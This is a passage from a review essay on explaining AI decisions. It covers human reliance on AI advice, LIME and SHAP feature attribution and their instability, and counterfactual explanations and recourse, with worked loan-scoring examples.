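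His main example of ignored advice is a 2023 experiment by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of a system that was right 86 percent of the time, and could then change their own. They earned extra money for correct answers. According to Buijsman, people got 55.5 percent right without the system and 53.9 percent with it, because they kept their original answer in 72 percent of disagreements.

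These figures are hard to reconcile. People who start at 55.5 percent accuracy and adopt a much more accurate system's answer in 28 percent of disagreements should improve. They would reach about 64 percent if they switched at random and their mistakes were independent of the system's. The two accuracy figures may come from different groups or stages of the experiment. The 72 percent figure is better evidence for Buijsman's point because it shows people rejecting most of the advice that could have helped them.

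Buijsman's main example of the opposite problem, relying too much on a system, is a field experiment in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so he knew which candidates were good enough. He randomly gave recruiters a system that was right always, about 85 percent of the time or about 75 percent of the time, or no system, and told those with a system roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters assessed four applications alone and eight with the system and feedback. The remaining 32 counted towards the results. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters who worked alone.

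| Help received | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75%-accurate system | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85%-accurate system | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect system | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better of the two imperfect systems made recruiters less attentive and less accurate. The evidence for lower accuracy is weak. The one-point gap between these groups in choosing whom to interview could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap was larger only on the score that also counted recruiters' confidence, where it was borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Recruiters with the 85 percent system clearly spent less time on each application than those with the weaker system, but about as long as those working alone. This suggests that the weaker system made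 people work harder, not that the stronger one made them less attentive.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. If recruiters had accepted everything the 85 percent system recommended, they would have been right 85 percent of the time, so using their own judgement lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even the recruiters with a perfect system, who knew that it was almost always right, overruled it often enough to score only about 85 percent. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect systems would appear again if someone repeated the experiment.

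Other studies provide better evidence of over-reliance. Buijsman describes a 2023 study of 758 consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's. Those who used it did 40 percent better at inventing products, but 23 percent worse on a business problem for which the model lacked important context. Consultants briefly trained to use it did worst on that problem. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that a poor AI adviser made people less accurate than they were unaided, unless they knew how poor it was. A good adviser made people more accurate whether or not they knew its quality, so accurate advice sometimes improves decisions without any explanation.

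These experiments support Buijsman's claim that a model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how good the final decisions will be. They don't show that explanation is the remedy. An institution could also remove the person from the decision, as Collins suggests, or tell people how accurate the system is.

Buijsman also replies that removing the person creates a problem, because somebody has to find and correct the mistakes that even a good system makes. When a decision goes wrong, an official who relied on an opaque system may blame the system, and nobody may know what caused the error. Better explanations might let developers fix the cause. Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can often do little with a faulty neural network except retrain it on different data. Researchers have begun to identify and alter the parts of a network that produce particular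 behaviour, though the effects are not always predictable. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

### Whether explanations improve reliance

Buijsman's argument works only if explanations help people tell good advice from bad, and standard explanations have a poor record of doing this. They usually show how much each input counted towards an output, or which change to the inputs would have reversed it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations of the first kind rarely help people and systems do better together than either would alone. Many studies have found that explanations made people worse at judging when to rely on a system.

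Buijsman notes that people who received such explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do next. He infers that the explanations never gave them understanding, so the experiments are weak evidence about what real understanding would achieve. That is plausible, but it defends explanations in general by conceding that most of the ones available to people don't produce understanding.

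Some explanations misdescribe the model. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit explanation that cites stable employment, which the model doesn't use. Others leave too much for the reader to interpret. Holm describes heat maps that show which part of a lung scan influenced a system's output, but not which features of that part did. Doctors are likely to assume that the system relied on whatever they would have noticed there.

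Even a correct explanation may give people nothing to check. Suppose a loan officer learns that credit history accounted for 30 percent of an applicant's score. The officer can't tell from this whether the score is right. If the explanation is instead that the applicant missed a payment in March, the officer can check the bank statement for that payment.

Explanations have worked better when they made answers easier to check. Buijsman cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 and de Jong and colleagues in 2025, in which task-specific explanations that made checking easier led people to follow bad advice less often and perform better overall. In a 2024 study by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

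More recent results are mixed:

- *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to accept correct advice than explanations based on features did. But people who saw examples were also less likely to stick to their own correct answers when the system was wrong.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overruled wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be chance.
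- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used a system's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. One participant reported checking the claims because of not trusting the system. The link may therefore run from distrust to checking.

The second of these studies shows how explanations can improve decisions without improving people's judgement. If a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, the study's figures imply that people would respond correctly in about 64 cases without explanations and 67 with them. The gain comes entirely from people agreeing with the system more often. This is useful while the system is usually right, but it doesn't protect people whose cases the system gets wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's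 trust is low, so that they counter unreasonable doubt without encouraging blind agreement.

### Roles that leave the decision explainable

Nobody can yet properly explain many of the best systems, so Buijsman suggests changing how they are used. He wants institutions to use opaque systems in roles where a person can explain the decision without referring to the system. He would avoid systems whose output is more or less the final decision, with a person there only to check it.

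One of his examples is a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019. The insurer's system scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without any help from the system, and pays many of them. A person can therefore explain every rejection. A lender could do the same by approving some loans automatically and having staff decide the others. This would cost more, and staff might make more mistakes than the model. They would also know that the system hadn't approved the applications they were assessing. The insurer deals with this by presenting such claims as complicated cases that need human attention.

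Breast-cancer screening is a harder test of the proposal. Two radiologists normally examine each woman's images. Buijsman describes a Swedish study in which one radiologist and one AI system examined them independently, and women went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. The procedure saved a lot of work and detected more cancers. Buijsman thinks it meets his standard because the final diagnosis doesn't depend on the system and the system doesn't influence the radiologist's reading.

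The proposal works well for a woman whom the radiologist flagged, since the radiologist can say what looked suspicious. It also works for the eventual diagnosis, which doctors can explain from the later tests. It works less well for a woman with a cancer that both the radiologist and the system missed. The radiologist can explain her own reading, but nobody can say why the system, which took the place of a second radiologist, found nothing.

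A woman whom only the system flagged is in a similar position. If she asks why she has to come back, the radiologist saw nothing wrong in the images and so can't give her a reason from them. The hospital can only tell her how often the women the system flags turn out to have cancer. That may well be a good enough reason for another scan, but it is the answer London, Durán and Jongsma would give.

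## Explaining a model by the weight of its inputs

The most common way to explain an opaque model's output is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered that output. A refused applicant might learn, for example, that her income lowered her score by 17 points and her debts lowered it by 12. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods, calculate these amounts differently.

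### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around a single case. For a loan application, LIME works roughly like this:

1. Make several thousand copies of the application and randomly change some of the inputs in each.
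2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real application.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, which multiplies each of a few inputs by a number and adds them up.

LIME explains the model using the numbers in *g*, the simple formula that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the model *f* near the applicant, *π* is the weighting by closeness to the applicant, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity.

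LIME can reveal a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94 percent of the time. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. A developer who saw this would know not to trust the model on messages from other sources.

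Ribeiro and colleagues accept that some models are so irregular, even near the case being explained, that no simple formula describes them faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user the result.

### SHAP

SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players, and the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score as the payout. The share of input *i* is

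*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *F* is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the applicant's own values are put in for the group *S* and the other inputs stay at the baseline. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when *i* joins the group. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

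An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the applicant's value for that input is added, across every possible order of adding the values one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output by dividing it into shares among the inputs, only this one meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall.

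The calculation is slow because 20 inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs with different random numbers can pick out different inputs as important.

### What the shares tell an applicant

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants using only their income and debts, and the lender requires a score of 50. An average applicant scores 60. The table shows how the score changes when one woman's figures replace the average ones.

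| The applicant's own figures put in | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Income only | 50 |
| Debts only | 55 |
| Income and debts | 30 |

Adding her income first lowers the score by 10 points, and adding her debts then lowers it by another 20. Adding her debts first lowers the score by 5 points, and adding her income then lowers it by another 25. The average for income is (−10 − 25) / 2 = −17.5, and the average for debts is (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5. Together they account for the 30-point difference between her score and the average applicant's.

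She learns from this that both facts counted against her and that income counted somewhat more. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she has a reason to complain.

She might also use the shares to work out what would get her the loan, but they would mislead her. The table shows that she would score 55 with an average income and 50 with average debts, and either would be enough. If she instead added back the 17.5 points attributed to her income, she would expect a score of 47.5. The same calculation for her debts would give 42.5, so she would wrongly conclude that neither change was enough.

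This happens because half of the gap comes from the combination. Her income alone takes off 10 points and her debts alone take off 5, but together they take off another 15, which the Shapley formula splits equally. The two shares don't show the joint effect, or why the lender thinks a low income and high debts are so much worse together. She would need to know that reason to judge whether the rule is reasonable.

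Splitting joint effects can also change which reasons a lender gives. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to her measured risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two problems 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted problem would remove 4 points, more than correcting either problem named. If the lender had overstated how much credit she was using, the letter would give her no reason to check.

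A list of the inputs whose correction would help an applicant most can leave out the reasons for a penalty. If either of two problems triggers the penalty and she has both, correcting one would change nothing, so the list would include neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should simply provide such a list.

### The choice of baseline

The Shapley values also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The lender could choose someone who qualified instead of the average applicant. A person with her income and average debts would score exactly 50 and get the loan, and a person with her debts and an average income would also get it, with a score of 55.

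| Baseline | Baseline score | Share for income | Share for debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 60 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| Same income, average debts | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| Average income, same debts | 55 | −25 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, applicant and method, and each pair of shares adds up correctly. But the lender could tell her that the problem was mostly her income, entirely her debts or entirely her income.

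Shanklin and colleagues think a refusal letter should compare the applicant with people close to the pass mark, because it has to explain why she was refused rather than approved. Official American guidance accepts this method but also allows a comparison with all applicants. In the example, comparing her with people near the pass mark would not establish why she was refused, because comparisons with two successful applicants give opposite answers.

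A lender could average over several comparisons. With equal weight on the two successful applicants, the shares would be −12.5 for income and −10 for debts. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses such an average, but notes that shares can add up exactly even when the comparison is inappropriate. Someone still has to choose the comparison group and the weights.

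### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists often use several explanation methods on the same case and get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, all working for American technology or finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. One interviewee recalled a refused loan for which one method counted a bankruptcy as a factor towards refusal and another counted it as a factor against refusal.

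Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, and contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants. They trained a neural network on it and had each method rank the seven facts by importance for individual defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. The amount of disagreement varied a great deal with the task. It was generally worse on a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, and much milder for image recognition when LIME and SHAP both worked with the same patches of the picture.

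They also showed people who work with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

More recently, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found similar conflicts in explanations of a credit-risk system. Eight inputs appeared in both SHAP's and LIME's top ten for the system as a whole, but the two methods often ranked them differently. Owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP.

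Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, so two different results can both be correct. Suppose a model treats all incomes below £20,000 alike, and an applicant earns £12,000. SHAP may give her income a large negative share, because it puts her well below the average applicant. LIME may give it almost none, because small changes to her income would not change the model's output.

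Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as which baseline to use or how to leave an input out. For example, a program that leaves out an applicant's income can replace it with incomes from the whole population, or only from people who resemble her in other ways. The two options give different Shapley values when inputs are related, as income and debts usually are. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help an auditor understand why two explanations differ, but not determine which one the applicant should get.

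### Impossibility theorems

Even if lenders agreed on one method, its results might not show how the model would respond to a change in its inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's effect.

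A model with a single input shows the basic problem. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, an applicant scores 40, and the average score is 60. Completeness requires income's share to be −20. The share is −20 whether a small pay rise would increase her score, reduce it or leave it unchanged, because the difference between 40 and 60 does not show how the score changes just above her present income.

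Bilodeau and colleagues showed that extra inputs don't remove the problem. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share one cares to name, there is a model that has both. Now imagine a test that looks only at the shares and says whether a pay rise would help. Its sensitivity is its chance of saying yes, in the worst case, when a rise would help. Its specificity is its chance of saying no, in the worst case, when a rise would not help. The theorem says that

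sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1.

The result holds only if the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, the baseline includes values further away, and the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. It doesn't apply if the lender is known to use a simple linear model. It also concerns only the worst case, so it leaves open whether attributions work reasonably well on the models people actually build.

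Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables, including one of credit applications, and three of them sets of images. They took 20 cases from each dataset, varied each input they tested by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether the attributions had indicated how the model would respond. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. The networks for the tables were small, so a lender's model might give different results. Still, the experiments show that the theorem applies to more than a few contrived models.

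Their alternative is to ask a precise question and run the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 percent probability, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten inputs. A lender could easily do this, but an applicant would need the lender to give her access to the model or do the runs for her, as it would to produce a counterfactual explanation.

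### Whether recent work has solved these problems

Research from 2025 and 2026 has produced partial repairs but has also found new sources of instability, including retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are closely related, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. In their example, a lender trains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Income can rank as the most important input about half the time, and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. Caraker and colleagues found instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

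They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP values, which makes rankings reverse less than 1 percent of the time. However, inputs the data can't separate then come out tied. If the lender uses only one of the models to make decisions, that model may have relied mainly on income, and a tie between income and debts would misdescribe how it decided to refuse the applicant. The lender could avoid this by averaging the models' decisions too.

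The theorem is about an input's importance across a whole model, so it applies less directly to one person's refusal. Instability also affects some inputs more than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit-card defaults in Taiwan, found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept roughly the same rank across models, while the ranks of those in the middle varied. The first reason in a refusal letter may therefore be more dependable than the third or fourth.

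Explanations can also change when the model stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped people's ages into bands. Depending on the test, this changed the predicted class in 0.8 to 5.8 percent of cases. But in 45 to 94 percent of cases, the SHAP explanation changed considerably while the prediction stayed the same. LIME's explanations seemed less affected, partly because they already varied a lot between runs.

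Attributions can also give credit to inputs that are unrelated to what the model predicts. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual. LIME and SHAP may then assign importance to age, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

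*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a correction that reduced such errors on a standard benchmark. Whether it improves an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". The correction helps answer the second question, but it could make answers to the first worse by hiding an input that affected the applicant's score.

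In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) tried to give attribution a better foundation, arguing that the usual conditions, such as completeness, are too restrictive. They start with the simplest possible models, which output 1 if the inputs fall within certain ranges and 0 otherwise. They choose how to divide credit among the inputs of those models, then extend that choice to more complicated models. Different initial choices lead to different existing methods, so the framework makes the choice explicit but doesn't establish which one is right.

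Researchers have tests for how faithful an explanation is, meaning how well it describes what determined the output, but these tests conflict too. One common test removes the inputs that an explanation names and checks whether the score changes. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether the score stays the same. Suppose the lender in the earlier example had named only the woman's income. Replacing it with an average income raises her score from 30 to 55, so the explanation does well on the first test. Keeping only her income gives a score of 50, which would have got her the loan, so the explanation does badly on the second.

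Shanklin and colleagues studied these two tests and a third, which checks whether shares predict changes in the score. They proved that the tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what an explanation should claim. If they are right, better software can't solve the whole problem. The repairs made so far work only once people have decided which question the explanation should answer.

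### How a scorecard explains itself

Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A scorecard is a good example. Suppose a lender requires 50 points and publishes this card:

| | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | under £20,000: 5 | £20,000–£40,000: 15 | over £40,000: 25 |
| Debts as a share of income | over half: 5 | a quarter to half: 15 | under a quarter: 25 |
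| Missed payments in two years | two or more: 0 | one: 10 | none: 20 |

An applicant who earns £30,000, owes more than half of that and has missed no payments gets 15 + 5 + 20 = 40 points. She can check the lender's arithmetic and the facts it used. She can also see that moving up one band for either income or debts would get her the loan. Nobody has to imitate the model or estimate anything, and the order in which she adds the points doesn't matter.

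Even with the card, her "main reason" for refusal depends on the baseline. Compared with the maximum, she lost 10 points on income and 20 on debts, so the main reason would be her debts. But if the average applicant gets 22 points for income and 10 for debts, she is 7 points behind that person on income and 5 behind on debts, so the main reason would be her income. The choice of baseline does much less harm here, because she can see the whole card and make either comparison herself.

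Haufe and colleagues warn that simple models can also give weight to inputs unrelated to what they predict, so a reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a legible card. Caraker and colleagues find that Lasso, a common technique for producing short models, tends to use one of two related inputs and ignore the other, so a lender might have ended up with a different card that worked about as well. The lender also still has to justify the points that income earns, because the card doesn't include the reason for them.

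Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that post-hoc explanations create the false impression that lawmakers needn't choose between interpretable models and opaque ones that may be more accurate. They object, among other things, that such explanations aren't unique. This matters for the argument about rights as well as for engineering.

### Discretion over the explanation

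Vredenburgh, following Scanlon, treats a right to explanation as a limit on the discretion of powerful institutions. But a lender that can justify several explanations equally well has discretion over which one to give. In the two-input example, it could write "the main reason was your income" or "the main reason was your debts", and a standard method would support either. A supplier with an interest in the result can also shape an explanation to its advantage.

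The two letters don't conflict, as the lender might point out, because her income was the main reason compared with one person and her debts were the main reason compared with another. The lender would be more honest if it stated the comparison in its letter, but the choice of comparison would still affect her. If she is told about her debts, she will check the record of her debts and may never find a mistake in her income.

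A loan officer can also choose which of her reasons to give, but applicants can then expect her to apply the same reason to others. It is harder to expect this consistency from a lender that explains its decisions with Shapley values, because the same income can receive a different value in the next applicant's case.

If lenders fixed the method and the baseline in advance and used them for everyone, they could not pick whichever explanation was most convenient in a particular case. The choice of method and baseline would still favour some kinds of explanation over others, but regulators and the public could argue about it openly.

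In the two-input example, the lender could do better still by sending the applicant all four scores. She could use them to work out the shares for any of the three baselines and to see that changing either her income or her debts would be enough. Twenty inputs would produce more than a million scores, so the lender would have to choose which to show her.

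## Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision. Someone refused a loan may care more about this than about how much each input counted. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant earning £30,000 and tells him that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted institutions to provide such an explanation with every automated decision, favourable or not, so that people could understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works, and the lender doesn't have to reveal it.

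### Finding the nearest approval

Instead of adjusting a model's weights, as training does, Wachter and colleagues keep them fixed and adjust the applicant. A computer searches for an imaginary applicant who resembles the real one as closely as possible but gets the score she needed. The formula is

arg min<sub>*x*′</sub> max<sub>*λ*</sub> *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the list of the real applicant's inputs, *x*′ is the altered list, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered list, and *y*′ is the target score. The first term is zero when the altered list's score equals the target, and it grows as the score gets further from the target. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered list is from the real one. *λ* sets how heavily the gap in score counts compared with *d*. In practice the computer finds the *x*′ with the smallest total, raises *λ*, and repeats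 until the score is close enough to the target.

"Nearest" needs a definition, because pounds of income and years in a job have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input usually varies between people, then adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

MAD<sub>*k*</sub> is the median absolute deviation of input *k*. Suppose five borrowers earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000. The median is £30,000, and the five incomes differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000. The median of those differences is £10,000, so the one high earner has little effect on the MAD. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones also tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to explain.

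The choice of distance can matter a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one student with a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they asked what would bring the prediction down to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the answer included a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the distance above, the answer left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

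### Several true explanations

The applicant from the two-input example scored 30, and the lender required 50. She would have scored 50 with average debts or 55 with an average income. Either change alone would have reversed the refusal, although income had the larger Shapley value. The lender could therefore truthfully write either "you would have got the loan if your debts had been average" or "you would have got the loan if your income had been average".

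Suppose a refused loan applicant earns £12,000 less than average and owes £9,000 more. We can compare two changes, raising her income to the average or cutting her debt to the average, though a full search might find that a smaller rise in income was enough. Two lenders using the same model could still disagree about which change is closer to her actual situation, because the spread of incomes and debts may differ between their past borrowers.

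| | MAD of income | MAD of debts | Distance: earn £12,000 more | Distance: owe £9,000 less | Nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | £10,000 | £3,000 | 1.2 | 3 | Income |
| Lender B | £4,000 | £6,000 | 3 | 1.5 | Debts |

Neither distance measures how hard the change would be for her. She might have a relative willing to pay off her debts or an employer offering extra shifts, and the lender's records wouldn't show either.

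Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful one, and recommend giving people several different explanations. A decision based on 20 inputs may have hundreds of possible explanations, so somebody still has to choose which to give. The software's designers make part of that choice when they pick a method for generating explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual, some giving necessary reasons for a decision and others sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type.

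The right choice also depends on what the explanation is for. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the easiest thing to change may not be what counted most against the applicant. If a model penalised her heavily for something she can't change, advice about her debts could mislead her into thinking she could have controlled the outcome. *From Explanation to Recommendation* treats the choice as a problem of recommendation rather than explanation. It proposes judging the advice by the capability approach, an ethical theory centred on what people are really able to do and be.

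### The moral case for recourse

A person has recourse if she can obtain a better decision by changing something within her power. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse is valuable because it supports people's ability to make and carry out long-term plans. People reach distant goals through chains of steps. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to look after her family. A refusal at the first step threatens all the others, and she can't make a sensible new plan without knowing what would get her a different answer. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a study of suspended driving licences in New Jersey, in which 42 percent of the people affected reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45 percent couldn't find another job.

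Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they compare recourse to friendship. A friend favours you now and would still favour you if your circumstances changed. Similarly, a person has recourse if she knows she could get a bad decision reversed. This helps her even if nobody ever refuses her anything, because she can commit to a long-term plan without worrying that one decision will ruin it. They add that a follower of Kant could reach the same conclusion from human dignity, which Kant based on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

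Vredenburgh cites this argument in *The Right to Explanation* when she describes the part of informed self-advocacy that involves planning around rules. But she wants lenders to state the rule itself, which would let a borrower compare many ways of qualifying instead of seeing only the one that a counterfactual gives.

Information counts as recourse only if the person can act on it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only route into the profession is risky surgery. Telling him so might suggest that he has only himself to blame if he declines. They propose a limit on how burdensome a recommended change may be. The institution would still describe a change that exceeded the limit, but would say that it was probably too onerous to pursue. If a large share of people faced changes above the limit, that would be a sign the system needed reform.

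A critic might say that recourse puts another burden on individuals, and that the people who need it most have the least time and money to use it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano answer that recourse already exists and that the rich have most of it, since they can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled or call in a favour to get a job. They want to distribute it better. This is a good defence of recourse, but it doesn't show that counterfactual explanations will spread it evenly, since advice to earn £12,000 more is much more useful to someone with a degree and some savings than to someone with neither.

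### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions behind such advice. One is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. But an applicant can increase her income only indirectly, such as by looking for a better-paid job, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and each of these may affect other inputs too.

Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two for every year in the current job, and requires 40 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 36. The lender correctly tells her that she would have qualified with £4,000 more income.

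| What she does next | Income points | Job points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Moves to a job paying £34,000 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Waits a year and gets a £2,000 raise | 32 | 8 | 40 |

If she follows the advice by changing jobs, she ends up further from qualifying for a loan than when she started, whereas half the recommended raise is enough if she stays in her current job. The letter didn't mention her years in the job, so she had no reason to think that leaving would hurt her application.

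Wachter and colleagues admit that their method treats inputs as independent, but they argue that this is reasonable when a person is looking for mistakes in her records, because an error in one entry needn't affect the others. This argument works for contestation. If the lender has overstated her debts, she can learn which entry to check from "you would have qualified with lower debts", without knowing how her debts affect the rest of her finances. The argument fails for recourse, because she has to change her actual circumstances, and changing one can affect others. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano have drafted a letter that serves both purposes by separating them. It lists the changes, explains how to appeal if the new description already fits the recipient, and gives everyone else a deadline for making the changes.

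The advice also ignores the rest of a person's life. An applicant might be about to change jobs to get better health insurance when a lender advises her to stay in her current job. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who fails to find a post. Research universities tell him to publish more, but small teaching colleges tell him to stop publishing and teach, so he can't follow both pieces of advice.

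A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the recommended value loses the benefit. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan, and she might never learn that a different change would have got her a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues warn that the lender could base its advice on whichever rate made it the most profit.

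A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about each applicant's health, family and plans. But collecting this information would invade the privacy of the people whose autonomy the advice is meant to protect. Barocas and colleagues suggest that institutions at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also think a legal duty to act in the recipient's interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client, is worth exploring.

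### Changing the score and changing the person

To predict the effect of an applicant's actions, a lender needs to know what causes what. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree in software engineering or often post code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The company could therefore advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to post code more often. Studying would make her a better programmer, but posting is mostly an effect of being one, and she could install a tool that posts every day without improving her skills.

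They compare three methods. A standard counterfactual finds the nearest inputs that the model would accept. The other two look for the least costly action *a* that meets one of these conditions:

- Causal recourse: *P*(the model accepts her | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*
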